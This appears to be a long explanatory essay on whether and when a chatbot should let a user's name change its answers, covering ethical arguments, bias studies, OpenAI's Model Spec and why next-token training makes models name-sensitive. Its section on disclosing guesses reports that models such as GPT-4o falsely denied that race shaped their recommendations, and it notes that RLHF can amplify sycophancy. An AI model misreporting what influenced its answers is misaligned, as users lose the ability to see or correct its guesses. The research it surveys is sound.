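Gendler allows for something similar when she discusses experiments by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Participants thought it legitimate for insurers to charge more in risky neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with the residents' race. Many then rejected the figures altogether. Gendler sees a drawback in ignoring this information, but she also describes people who take the base rate into account and choose not to charge according to it, because they think fairness requires spreading the risk more evenly.

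*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) makes a related reply to Gendler, arguing that people do not activate everything they have learned and can arrange their surroundings so that biased associations stay inactive. Knowing about stereotypes is also useful. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* points out that someone who knew nothing about them could not recognise when other people were applying them. A chatbot that had never learned that people mistake women for assistants could do little to help a woman who asked how to respond when it happens to her.

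We should also check that a statistic applies to the people in question. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* argues that projecting statistics about social groups from the past into the future is harder to justify than it looks. Even if we knew exactly what jobs women named Ashley do, we would not know what Ashleys who type "ece" into a chatbot want. Engineering students may be more likely to use the abbreviation, or to use chatbots. So the first assumption of the expected-value argument, that the probabilities are correct, could easily be false here.

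### Guesses that the user cannot see

Franklin could see what the woman had assumed and correct her. Users of a chatbot often can't. An Ashley who wanted circuits will notice if she gets finger-painting, but she won't notice that her salary estimate is slightly lower than Anthony's or her explanation slightly simpler. Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a system changes an answer because of a guess about the user that the user neither stated nor asked for. Eloundou and colleagues' warning about stereotypes that no single user notices applies to such guesses.

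A chatbot can partly answer this objection by stating its assumption: "I've taken ECE to mean early childhood education; tell me if you meant engineering." If Ashley can correct the mistake with a single message, a wrong guess might lose only 0.5 points instead of 2. Guessing preschool would then be worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, which is better than covering both fields.

That message shows what the chatbot assumed but not why. If it added "because your name is Ashley", many users would be offended, including some for whom the guess was right. A developer who would be embarrassed to display the reason should probably not let the chatbot act on it. The chatbot may not be able to report subtle differences in tone or detail, so those are harder to disclose.

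Secrecy can also harm users whom the chatbot treats equally, because they can't tell that it does. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey of Muslims whose participants assumed their name was one of the most important factors in how a language model might unfairly assess them. In another survey they cite, 19% of job applicants said they had altered their names because they feared discrimination. Users with similar worries may give a chatbot a false name, or avoid asking it for help with a document that contains their real one.

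The objection is to guesses that users cannot find out about or challenge, not to uses of the name that they have requested or can plainly see.

### The same guess in millions of chats

If one careers adviser wrongly assumes that Ashley is a preschool teacher, she can go to another who may not. But a chatbot that always guesses from the name will make the same mistake every time, and so will every other copy of the model. In the invented example, this happens to 40% of Ashleys. A chatbot that varied its guesses would be right less often overall, but it would not be wrong about the same people every time.

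Repetition may also affect how people see each other. If millions of women get slightly more suggestions about childcare and millions of men get slightly more about circuits, the suggestions could strengthen the pattern that produced them. This is plausible, but OpenAI's researchers say in their 2024 study that they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

The benefits of good guesses grow with the number of users, just as the harms of bad ones do. If using names raises a chatbot's share of correct answers from 60% to 70%, it will give 100,000 more correct answers per million requests. Scale alone therefore can't turn a beneficial policy into a harmful one. Scale matters most when the harms build up, either because the same people lose each time or because each repetition strengthens a stereotype. A developer should include those harms when estimating how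 much harm a wrong guess does, because an estimate based on a single chat will usually be too low.

Central control also has an advantage. A developer who finds a bad guess can try to correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a million human advisers.

### Unreliable and unchosen

Eloundou and colleagues give the unreliability of names as a simple reason to avoid differences based on them. It is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that names are useless. In the invented example, guessing from the name is wrong for about 40% of Ashleys but still improves the average answer. How unreliable a name can be before a chatbot should ignore it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

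It may also seem unfair for a chatbot to treat people differently because of their names, since most people did not choose them. This lack of choice seems to matter more when the treatment is a burden, such as a higher price, than when it is an attempt to help. Few people object when a doctor considers their age, for example, though they did not choose that either.

A stronger version of this complaint is that users have not agreed to such guesses. A woman who gives a chatbot her name so that it can sign her letters has not asked it to guess her sex and adjust its career advice. But if she writes "as a woman, what should I know about this job?", she wants it to take her sex into account. Her sex can be a proper basis for an answer in the second conversation and not in the first, even if the chatbot could have guessed it accurately.

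### Where the arguments agree

Most of these arguments allow a chatbot to act on a name when a mistake would do little harm, the user can see the assumption and correct it, and the answer does not demean anyone. They also support giving what users say about themselves more weight than what their names suggest, and not storing a guess as a fact. Even the expected-value argument gives little reason to guess when asking or covering both possibilities takes almost no effort.

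They disagree about guesses that are accurate and do no measurable harm. Lippert-Rasmussen's emphasis on harm gives little reason to object to them, while Hellman would object if they demean someone. Bolinger and Moss would ask whether the evidence justifies ignoring even a small chance of a mistake. They disagree most sharply about guesses that never affect the answer. Basu's view suggests that such a guess could still wrong the user, whereas on Enoch and Spectre's view the guess alone wrongs nobody.

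## When should a name change the answer?

Few people would object if a chatbot signed Ashley's e-mail with her name, but most would object if her name changed its answer to an arithmetic question. For some other requests, a guess from the name about the user's sex or background might help. The table sorts some typical requests, assuming that the name is the only information the chatbot has about the user.

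| Request | Should the name change the answer? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Write an e-mail to my landlord and sign it for me" | Yes | The signature is the name |
| "What does my name mean?" | Yes | The question is about the name |
| "Why does this Python loop never stop?" | No | The cause is in the code |
| "What salary should I ask for?", with the job, city, experience and current offer | No | The details are enough to answer |
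| "How do I say 'I'm tired' in Spanish?" | Contested | Men and women use different forms |
| "Write a story about an astronaut" | Contested | Some users may want a hero like themselves |
| "What should I cook for a family celebration?" | Contested | Customs differ, and a name hints at them |
| "What could be causing this pain in my lower abdomen?" | Contested | Some causes depend on the user's sex |

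### When the name is part of the task

Signatures, forms and greetings need the user's name, and so do questions about the name itself. An acrostic of the user's name has six lines for Ashley and seven for Anthony, so the same poem can't be correct for both.

Most of these tasks require only the spelling of the name. A chatbot can sign Ashley's e-mail without guessing whether Ashley is a woman, and the rest of the e-mail shouldn't depend on that guess. If the model writes Anthony a firm complaint to his landlord but writes Ashley an apologetic one, it has used the name for more than the signature.

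A few questions do depend on what people associate with a name. Lakisha might ask whether to put her full first name or only an initial on her résumé. A useful answer would mention the experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often. That would address her question about how employers may react to her name, and the chatbot wouldn't have to guess her race. A man named Andrea who is moving from Milan to Chicago might want to know that Americans will expect a woman.

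A stored name can also be the wrong one for the task. A parent who asks for help with a school registration form probably needs the child's name in the first box, so the chatbot should check before filling it in.

### When the answer should not depend on who asks

A bug in a Python loop is the same bug whoever wrote it. The name could still affect how simply the chatbot explains the bug, but what the user writes is a much better guide to that. Someone who asks why two threads are overwriting the same variable has shown that they know some programming.

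Salary advice is a harder case. Women earn less than men in many jobs, so a model might predict Ashley's next salary slightly more accurately by using her name. But she asked how much to request. If the chatbot suggests a lower figure because other women are paid less, and she follows its advice, she may get less than the employer was willing to pay. The advice would then help keep women's pay low.

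If Ashley leaves out her city or her experience, the chatbot should ask for it or give a range, because her name can't supply the missing facts. If she asks what women in her field usually earn, sex is part of the question, but her name is still irrelevant. An Anthony who asks the same thing should get the same figures.

### When the language requires a gender

In Spanish, a man who is tired says "estoy cansado" and a woman says "estoy cansada". A chatbot that always answers "cansado", whatever the user's name, treats every user as a man. In Hebrew the problem arises as soon as the chatbot addresses the user, because the word for "you" has masculine and feminine forms.

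A first name is better evidence here than in the other contested cases, since most American first names belong almost entirely to one sex. But the chatbot rarely needs that evidence for a short phrase, because it can give both forms in one line. Wang and colleagues mention that Google Translate does something similar. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, so the user sees both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

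Giving both masculine and feminine forms works badly in a two-page Spanish cover letter, because nobody could send a letter with every adjective written twice. The chatbot should then ask which form the user wants. It can store the answer, so it might not need to ask again for years. Asking also works for non-binary users, whose preferred forms the chatbot couldn't infer from a name.

### Food, clothing and holidays

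A name's cultural associations seem most useful when a user wants suggestions for a meal, an outfit or a celebration. Pawar, Arora and colleagues measured how strongly models act on these associations in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025). They took 900 first names from a dataset of Facebook users' names, the 30 most popular in each of 30 countries, half men's and half women's. They treated each country as a single culture, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

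The researchers gave each model the sentence "My name is", followed by one of the names, and asked a question about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. The questions did not mention any particular culture. Four models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Aya, Mistral and DeepSeek families, produced about 360,000 answers. The researchers also ran a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini.

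Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer leaned toward a particular culture, paying most attention to the first suggestion. An answer with suggestions from several cultures did not count. Models lean toward some cultures even when they have no name to go on, so the researchers subtracted that tendency:

score for a country = share of answers leaning toward it, for names from that country − share leaning toward it when the model has no name

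Suppose 25% of answers to users with Japanese names begin with something Japanese, compared with 2% of answers when no name is given. Japan's score is the difference, 23 percentage points.

The models presumed the most about people with Japanese, Korean, Indian and Russian names. Scores for Japan, Korea, India and the United States were between 20 and 35 points on all three topics. On average, names had the largest effect on questions about clothing, where the share of slanted answers rose from 0.1% without a name to 5% with one. For questions about traditions, it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. Questions containing the word "tradition" drew especially many slanted answers, but only when the model was given the user's name.

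It is less clear which names had the weakest effect. In their results, Pawar and colleagues point to names from Switzerland, Canada and Sweden, which led some models to give fewer local suggestions than they gave with no name. In their conclusion, they list Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines instead.

Only about 5% of answers across all the names were slanted, which is less than the judge's error rate. The judge disagreed with two PhD students on 9% of 300 sampled answers. Subtracting the no-name share removes these errors only if the judge makes them equally often with and without a name. They probably don't explain the large scores for Japan and Korea, but they might explain small differences between other countries.

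Names that several countries share had less effect on the answers, and the effect favored some of those countries over others. Answers to users named Maria leaned toward Mexico 11.5% of the time, Italy 9%, Spain 4.7% and Portugal 0.8%. A Portuguese Maria would get Mexican suggestions about 14 times as often as Portuguese ones. For Ashley, 10.7% of answers leaned toward the United States and 0.4% toward Canada.

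The researchers call this flattening, and they also tested it directly by asking the models to list the countries a name might come from and then choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, a model listed Canada but chose another country. The figure was 55% for both Brazil and the United Kingdom, and 20% for Italy.

The United States is the best single guess for "Ashley" because far more people live there than in Canada. But even with better data on names, a model that always makes the best single guess will be wrong about nearly every Canadian whose name is also common in the United States.

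Pawar and colleagues did not ask users what they wanted. They accept that a user named Takashi may welcome sushi suggestions, but they score those suggestions the same way when they annoy a Takashi whose family has lived in São Paulo for four generations. The study is good evidence that models guess a user's culture from a name, but it can't show how often the guess is unwelcome.

The test may also overestimate the effect of a stored name. Someone who writes "My name is Takashi" just before asking about dinner has volunteered the name, and it is the only thing the model knows about them. A name that was saved to Memory months ago, when Takashi signed an e-mail, is a much weaker sign that he wants it to affect the answer.

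### Telling the chatbot or letting it slip

Pawar's group calls these guesses implicit personalisation, a term from Jin and colleagues' *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024). In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues examined whether models distinguish implicit personalisation from personalisation the user has asked for.

Their example is a student who wants advice on universities. If the student adds "keep in mind, I am Black", the natural reading is that race should affect the recommendations. If the student only mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, the model may guess that the student is Black, but nothing in the request suggests that the student wants it to use that guess.

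The researchers sent about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They signalled the user's race by stating it, mentioning something associated with a racial group, or writing in dialect, but never by using a name. They used government statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

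Users' plain statements of their race had a strong effect, except for white users. Mentions of things associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect had a slight effect that was only sometimes significant. The models therefore distinguished between users who stated their race and users who only hinted at it, but they didn't ignore the hints. A name in Memory is more like a hint, because the user usually gave it for a purpose other than indicating their race.

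After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked the model whether the user's race had influenced it. For example, the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to Black users were on average 35.6% Black when it said yes and 15.9% Black when it said no. The average was 12.5% for requests that gave no hint of race. So GPT-4o's denials were wrong on average, although the difference from those requests was only about three percentage points.

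Kantharuban and colleagues report this pattern in every model for users who were not white. That is slightly too broad, because when GPT-4o-mini denied that race had influenced its university recommendations, the share of Black students was 11.18%, compared with 11.17% with no hint of race. Still, users can't rely on such a denial, and there is little reason to expect a model to be more accurate about the influence of a name.

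The study also found that recommendations for white users hardly changed when they stated their race, because the default answers already suited them by this measure. For GPT-4o, the average recommended neighbourhood was about 39% white either way. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their group equally well. A chatbot that ignored identity would keep this imbalance. However, the measure assumes that people want to live or study among members of their own group, and many have other priorities.

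Users who state their race may still get poorly personalised answers. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study. Models also emphasised science and technology courses for Asian users and agricultural courses for Black users. A user who says "keep in mind, I am Black" is asking the chatbot to consider race, which is not a request for stereotyped advice.

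### Heroes who match the user

A chatbot that writes a story about an astronaut has to decide who the astronaut is. Some readers enjoy stories about people like themselves, which is a reason to give a user named Ashley a heroine. But a chatbot that always matched the character's gender to the user's name would give girls only heroines and boys only heroes, and it would also misjudge the gender of some users.

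A better approach is to choose the hero's sex at random, whatever the user's name. If male and female heroes are equally likely, a user who reads ten stories has a 1 in 512 chance of getting ten heroes of the same sex. The model doesn't have to guess anything about the user, and a reader who prefers heroines can ask for them.

If Ashley asks for a story with herself as the hero, the chatbot should use her name. It can avoid guessing a pronoun by writing the story in the first or second person. But it has no reason to make Ashley the ship's nurse if it would make a user named Anthony the captain.

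### Health questions

Lower abdominal pain can come from an ovarian cyst or an ectopic pregnancy in people with ovaries, and from a twisted testicle in people with testicles. A doctor would take the patient's sex into account, so perhaps a chatbot should use the best evidence of it that it has, including the name.

Shortening a list of possible causes to match a user's name is risky because a missed cause can be dangerous. Even if names indicated the right sex for 95% of users, a chatbot that did this would omit relevant causes for up to 50,000 users in every million. Those users would include men named Ashley and some transgender men named Anthony, who may have ovaries. A name is evidence of how someone lives or what their parents expected, but a doctor needs to know about their anatomy.

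The chatbot can instead write "if you could be pregnant, get medical help now" and go on to the other causes. This adds one sentence and gives everyone the same warning. The chatbot can then ask about the user's anatomy and symptoms.

The chatbot should take the same approach to ancestry. Sickle-cell disease is more common among people with ancestors from parts of Africa, the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. If someone asks whether to get tested before having children, the chatbot can list those regions and explain why they matter. The user knows far more about their ancestors than the chatbot can learn from "Anthony" or even "Garcia".

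### Knowing that groups differ

These health answers mention differences between groups but don't depend on the user's name. To write them, a model needs difference awareness, which Wang and colleagues tested with 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of eight scenarios.

Four of the scenarios concern facts: the religious make-up of countries, the groups over-represented in an occupation, American discrimination law, and which religious groups have stronger grounds for seeking asylum. The other four depend on values: which assumption about a person would be more harmful, which of two offensive phrases is worse, whether an occupation should try harder to recruit a particular group, and who should avoid wearing a costume from someone else's culture.

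One of the legal questions involves a clothing shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. The model has to decide whether the shop could reject an applicant for wearing a baseball cap, for wearing a hijab, or for neither reason. The right answer is the baseball cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a model that treats all headwear alike gets the question wrong.

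The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions, where random guessing scores about 0.33. More capable models were better at limiting distinctions to the questions that warranted them, but no better at recognising the differences that mattered. Recognising these differences may therefore depend more on post-training than on general ability.

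Wang and colleagues then added four prompts that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias. One tells the model that it is illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. The prompts nearly always lowered the difference awareness of the three large models tested, with the asylum questions as the exception. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

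Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences had the opposite drawback, because the models also made unwarranted distinctions. The researchers doubt that any single prompt could specify when a difference is appropriate.

All of these questions state the groups outright, so the results don't show how well models judge when a name is relevant. The benchmark also leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and some scenarios rest on few distinct cases. The 2,000 legal questions, for example, come from rewording 66 situations that call for a distinction and 66 that don't.

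Even so, the study is relevant to names because it shows that a developer can go wrong by trying to suppress too much. Suppose Fatima asks whether her employer can forbid headwear. She hasn't said that she wears a hijab, and the chatbot doesn't need to guess. It can explain the rule about religious practice to her, and to Anthony if he asks. That answer treats the two names identically while recognising that the rule affects some groups differently. If a developer told the model to disregard religion so that it wouldn't guess from names, the model might leave out the explanation too.

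### Four policies for contested requests

A chatbot can ignore the user's name, guess from it silently, guess from it and say so, or ask the user. The table shows how each policy would work for the contested requests.

| Request | Ignore the name | Guess silently | Guess and say so | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm tired" in Spanish | Give both forms | A learner may not notice the wrong form | Easy to correct | Worthwhile for a long text |
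| A story about an astronaut | Vary the hero at random | Users can't see the pattern | Spoils the story | Rarely necessary |
| A celebration meal | Suggest dishes from several cuisines | Misjudges many people with shared names | May seem presumptuous | Ask about tastes and customs |
| Abdominal pain | Cover both sexes | May omit a dangerous cause | Useful only if the user reads the note | Ask after any urgent warning |

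Ignoring the name works only if the chatbot also avoids a narrow default. When Pawar's group gave no name, the models' suggestions came disproportionately from a few countries, including the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. A chatbot that suggests pasta to everyone ignores the user's name but still favors one culture. For most contested requests, it can do better by deliberately suggesting a range of options.

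Guessing silently doesn't interrupt anyone. It is defensible when a mistake would do almost no harm, for example if the chatbot gives Ashley both Spanish forms and puts "cansada" first. Otherwise it is usually the worst of the four options, because users can't correct a guess they don't know about, and the chatbot may falsely deny having guessed if they ask. The answer can also be worse. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model gave lower-quality answers to users it assumed belonged to minority groups.

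If a chatbot discloses an assumption it has made from the user's name, it should do so before answering. An assumption stated first can shape the answer, whereas an explanation added afterward may not match what influenced it. Even when the assumption comes first, the name is still in the context and may affect the answer in ways the chatbot doesn't mention.

Asking the user is the most accurate policy, provided the chatbot asks about what matters for the request. If the user wants dinner ideas, "What does your family like to eat?" is much less intrusive than "Are you Korean?" and more useful, because many Koreans will want something else for dinner and many people who want Korean food are not Korean.

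But the user has to send another message to answer each question, and a chatbot that asked one before every recipe would be tiresome. Questions make most sense when the answer will be long, when a mistake would be serious, or when the chatbot can reuse the reply. Kantharuban and colleagues want users to know when a system has inferred their identity and to control how it uses that information. A stored preference that the user has stated and can edit comes closer to this than any guess from a name.

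### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. An everyday example is "what should I cook for a family celebration?"

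The revised Model Spec includes a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. A name in Memory is evidence of this kind, but how useful it is depends on the request. A model can use the name to sign an e-mail, but can infer little from it about what someone wants for dinner.

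Earlier versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranked some of the relevant principles. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to never letting personalisation in products such as ChatGPT override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the lowest rank. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version, with "Uphold fairness" above the user-level rules and guidelines. On that ranking, a wish to personalise could not excuse unfair treatment, but the ranking helps only after someone has decided which uses of a name are unfair.

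The same list includes a guideline to state assumptions and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate, which supports two of the four policies. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that, for the sake of fairness, people should be able to find out why an AI system treats them as it does and to object. Users can't do either when their recommendations depend on an undisclosed guess.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October revision with the previous version and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. By that standard, an example about a user named Maria who wants ideas for a holiday meal would be more useful than one about signing an e-mail, where the answer is obvious.

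The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people now use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

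## Why does predicting text make a model sensitive to names?

Training on text rewards a model for using anything in the context that helps predict what comes next, and a name often helps a little. A developer who wants the model to ignore names is therefore working against this training objective. Post-training can weaken or strengthen the model's sensitivity to names.

### The best predictor uses the name

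At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8. The model lowers its loss by giving that token a higher probability.

The lowest average loss comes from matching the true frequencies. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) sets out the standard identity behind this:

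average loss = uncertainty that remains given the context + divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

Training can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. So if some continuation is more frequent after "Ashley" than after "Anthony" in otherwise identical text, the best predictor gives it a higher probability after "Ashley". This is true whether the difference comes from how Ashleys live, a stereotype that writers repeat, or the particular websites the developer collected.

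Suppose the two names are equally common, and a certain answer follows with probability 0.5 after Ashley and 0.1 after Anthony. A predictor that ignores the name has to use a single probability, q, for both. Its average loss is

½ × [−0.5 log₂ q − 0.5 log₂(1 − q)] + ½ × [−0.1 log₂ q − 0.9 log₂(1 − q)] = −0.3 log₂ q − 0.7 log₂(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.3, which is the average of 0.5 and 0.1. With more names, the best name-blind predictor is still an average, weighted by how often each name n occurs with the request x:

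p(y | x) = the sum, over all names n, of P(n | x) × p(y | x, n)

The table shows what ignoring the name costs in the example.

| | Loss using the name | Loss ignoring the name | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After Ashley | 1.000 bits | 1.126 bits | 0.126 bits |
| After Anthony | 0.469 bits | 0.637 bits | 0.168 bits |
| Average | 0.734 bits | 0.881 bits | 0.147 bits |

The extra 0.147 bits is the conditional mutual information between the name and the answer, which measures how much we learn about the answer from the name once we know the request. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, prove that an additional input reduces an ideal predictor's expected loss by this quantity. *MinShap* (2026) proves that ignoring an input leaves the expected loss unchanged only if the answer is independent of that input, given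 the predictor's other inputs. A model that ignores names can therefore do long division just as well, but it predicts less accurately wherever names and continuations are correlated.

A saving of 0.147 bits means that the name-aware predictor gives the actual continuation about 11% more probability on (geometric) average. The saving is much larger for pronouns. If "her" follows one name 99% of the time and "his" follows another 99% of the time, knowing the name saves about 0.92 bits. Training therefore strongly pushes a model to learn which names belong to women, and the model can then use that information when it suggests projects.

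More context usually makes the name less useful. For example, a guide price nearly eliminated the gaps in GPT-4's offers for used cars. But context can also make the name more useful, because, as *Breaking Free from MMI* points out, one input can be more informative together with another than it is alone. This may have happened in the car-offer study when adding house descriptions created a racial gap.

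The derivation applies to an ideal predictor, but a real model can miss weak correlations or carry them over from its training text to chat requests, where they may not hold.

### The path of a name through the model

Nearly all chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the vectors for names reflected gender, race, religion and age to varying degrees.

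The vectors then pass through many layers, each of which includes an operation called attention. At every position in the text, attention computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. Leaving out a scaling constant, the resulting weight is

weight(i, j) = exp(queryᵢ · keyⱼ) / the sum of exp(queryᵢ · keyₖ) over all positions k up to i

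The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to update the vector at position i. If "Ashley" is in a Memory entry 200 tokens before the request, some of its value can reach the end of the request in a single step. Information from the name can also travel indirectly, since one layer may add some of it to the vector for "ece" and a later layer may pass that on. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

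Nothing in this design marks the name as irrelevant. The name and the request are represented by the same kind of vector and processed the same way, and in standard attention no weight is exactly zero. Training can still make the name's influence negligible. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that a model's activations contained information about the identity of a person described in the prompt, but that replacing the whole identity hardly changed the opinions the model predicted. In one version of Mistral 7B, the change was only 3.9% of the model's total error.

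The last step, which converts scores to probabilities, helps explain why names affect some requests and not others. When only two continuations are plausible, their probabilities depend on the difference between their scores. If the scores start equal, a name that shifts the difference by 2.2 changes the probabilities from 50% each to 10% and 90%. But if one continuation already leads by 10 points, the same shift raises the other's probability only from about 0.005% to 0.04%. A name can therefore matter more when a request contains an ambiguous abbreviation, which leaves the scores close together, than when it asks for a sum with one right answer.

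### How one word can change the whole answer

The software that samples a token in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose it draws the same number for Ashley and Anthony. Ashley's answer starts with preschool projects if the number is below 0.5, and Anthony's does if it is below 0.1. Their answers then start differently whenever the number is between 0.1 and 0.5, which happens in 40% of draws. A smaller difference in probability, such as 0.50 versus 0.49, would make the openings differ in only 1% of draws, but the rest of those answers could be completely different.

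Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for words with this kind of effect in answers from GPT-3.5. They took one answer to each question and went through it token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance, they substituted it and had the model finish the answer 30 times.

One question required the model to identify an American actress. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. After the model wrote "Mia", nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

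The researchers detected at least one abrupt change of this kind in 27% to 43% of the answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, but in only 7% of stories. The rate in ordinary fiction is probably higher, because each story had to end in one of two ways the researchers supplied, and they tracked only the ending, so a change in the hero's sex or job would not have counted.

The same prompt can also produce different answers, even when the software always picks the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a small reasoning model whose accuracy varied by up to 9%, and whose answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens in length, depending on the number and type of processors and how many requests they handled together. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause in commercial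 services is that a server's load changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Two users with different names may therefore get different answers only because one wrote at a busier time.

### Is it the name or just the extra words?

A line that gives the user's name also makes the prompt longer, and models respond to almost any added or changed words. That may be why Black and white names had such similar effects in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

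Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested how much of an apparent gender effect comes from rewording. They gave 919 medical exam questions about individual patients to the model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

A fair control has to change about as much text as the swap does. Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice about managing the problem at home in 6% of 100 clinical cases when the researchers paraphrased 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they paraphrased 60%. They then compared changes of gender and style with paraphrases of matching size. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender.

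Repeating the same prompt to measure random variation was not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, question and change, the change had more effect than repeating the prompt, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly greater than a paraphrase's.

A flip rate ignores direction, so these results don't show that gender is harmless. Suppose a paraphrase changes 15 answers in 100, about half toward more care and half toward less. Suppose also that changing the patient from a man to a woman changes 15, all toward less care. The flip rates are the same, but only the second change disadvantages women.

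Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the effect in another experiment, in which Qwen3-32B judged whether a biography belonged to a professor or a nurse. Making the subject a woman lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. This small but clear effect rarely changed the model's choice, because the score differences had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. In a borderline case, though, a shift of 0.5 would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

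Two other audits from 2026, both of decisions about third parties, also found that incidental features of a test mattered at least as much as the names or groups in it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure which was larger. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared patients of different races and sexes across 24 configurations of 17 models. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, yet the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. The null result is much firmer for pain ratings than for opioids, where a smaller study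 in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide contrary evidence in *DRIFTLENS*. They asked four models 422 questions whose answers should not depend on the user, and sorted each step of the models' reasoning by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm. Adding a fact about the user, such as age, gender or disability, significantly changed the sequence of values for all ten kinds of fact and all four models, while adding meaningless filler had no significant effect.

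But punctuation and filler are a weak comparison for a personal fact. A line about the user's bicycle might have changed the reasoning too, and the study did not include one. The study also used explicit statements instead of names, and names usually have weaker effects.

### What a made-up name adds to a test

A researcher can separate these influences by comparing real names with an irrelevant line and a made-up name. The table gives invented results for the "ece" request.

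| Line in Memory | Answers with preschool projects |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| "The user prefers metric units" | 38% |
| A made-up name | 40% |
| Anthony | 36% |
| Ashley | 46% |

Compared with no line at all, the name Ashley makes preschool projects 16 points more likely and Anthony makes them 6 points more likely. But an irrelevant line adds 8 points, and a made-up name without familiar associations adds 10. Compared with the made-up name, Ashley raises the share of preschool projects by 6 points and Anthony lowers it by 4. Without these controls, a researcher would get the direction of Anthony's effect wrong.

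*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used a neutral word as a control. Inserting "Black" into a selection task raised five models' average F1, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102, and inserting "White" raised it by 0.025. Inserting "standing" in the same place lowered it by 0.008, so simply adding a word did not explain the two increases.

Two names may also differ in ways unrelated to gender, such as how the model divides them into tokens. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) linked differences in how models treat first names to both the number of tokens in a name and its demographic associations. A made-up name also has a spelling and may sound feminine or foreign, so testing just one is not enough. Testing many made-up names of similar length shows how much the model's responses vary between arbitrary names, and a real group difference should exceed that variation. Young and Matthews similarly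 recommend using several real names per group, because with only one, a group effect can't be distinguished from a quirk of that name.

### How rewards change the incentive

After post-training, the goal is no longer just to match the frequencies in text. A common version of reward training seeks high rewards while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result is

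new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the model's original answers, it is positively correlated with exp(β × reward). Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any trait of an answer, including a guess based on a name.

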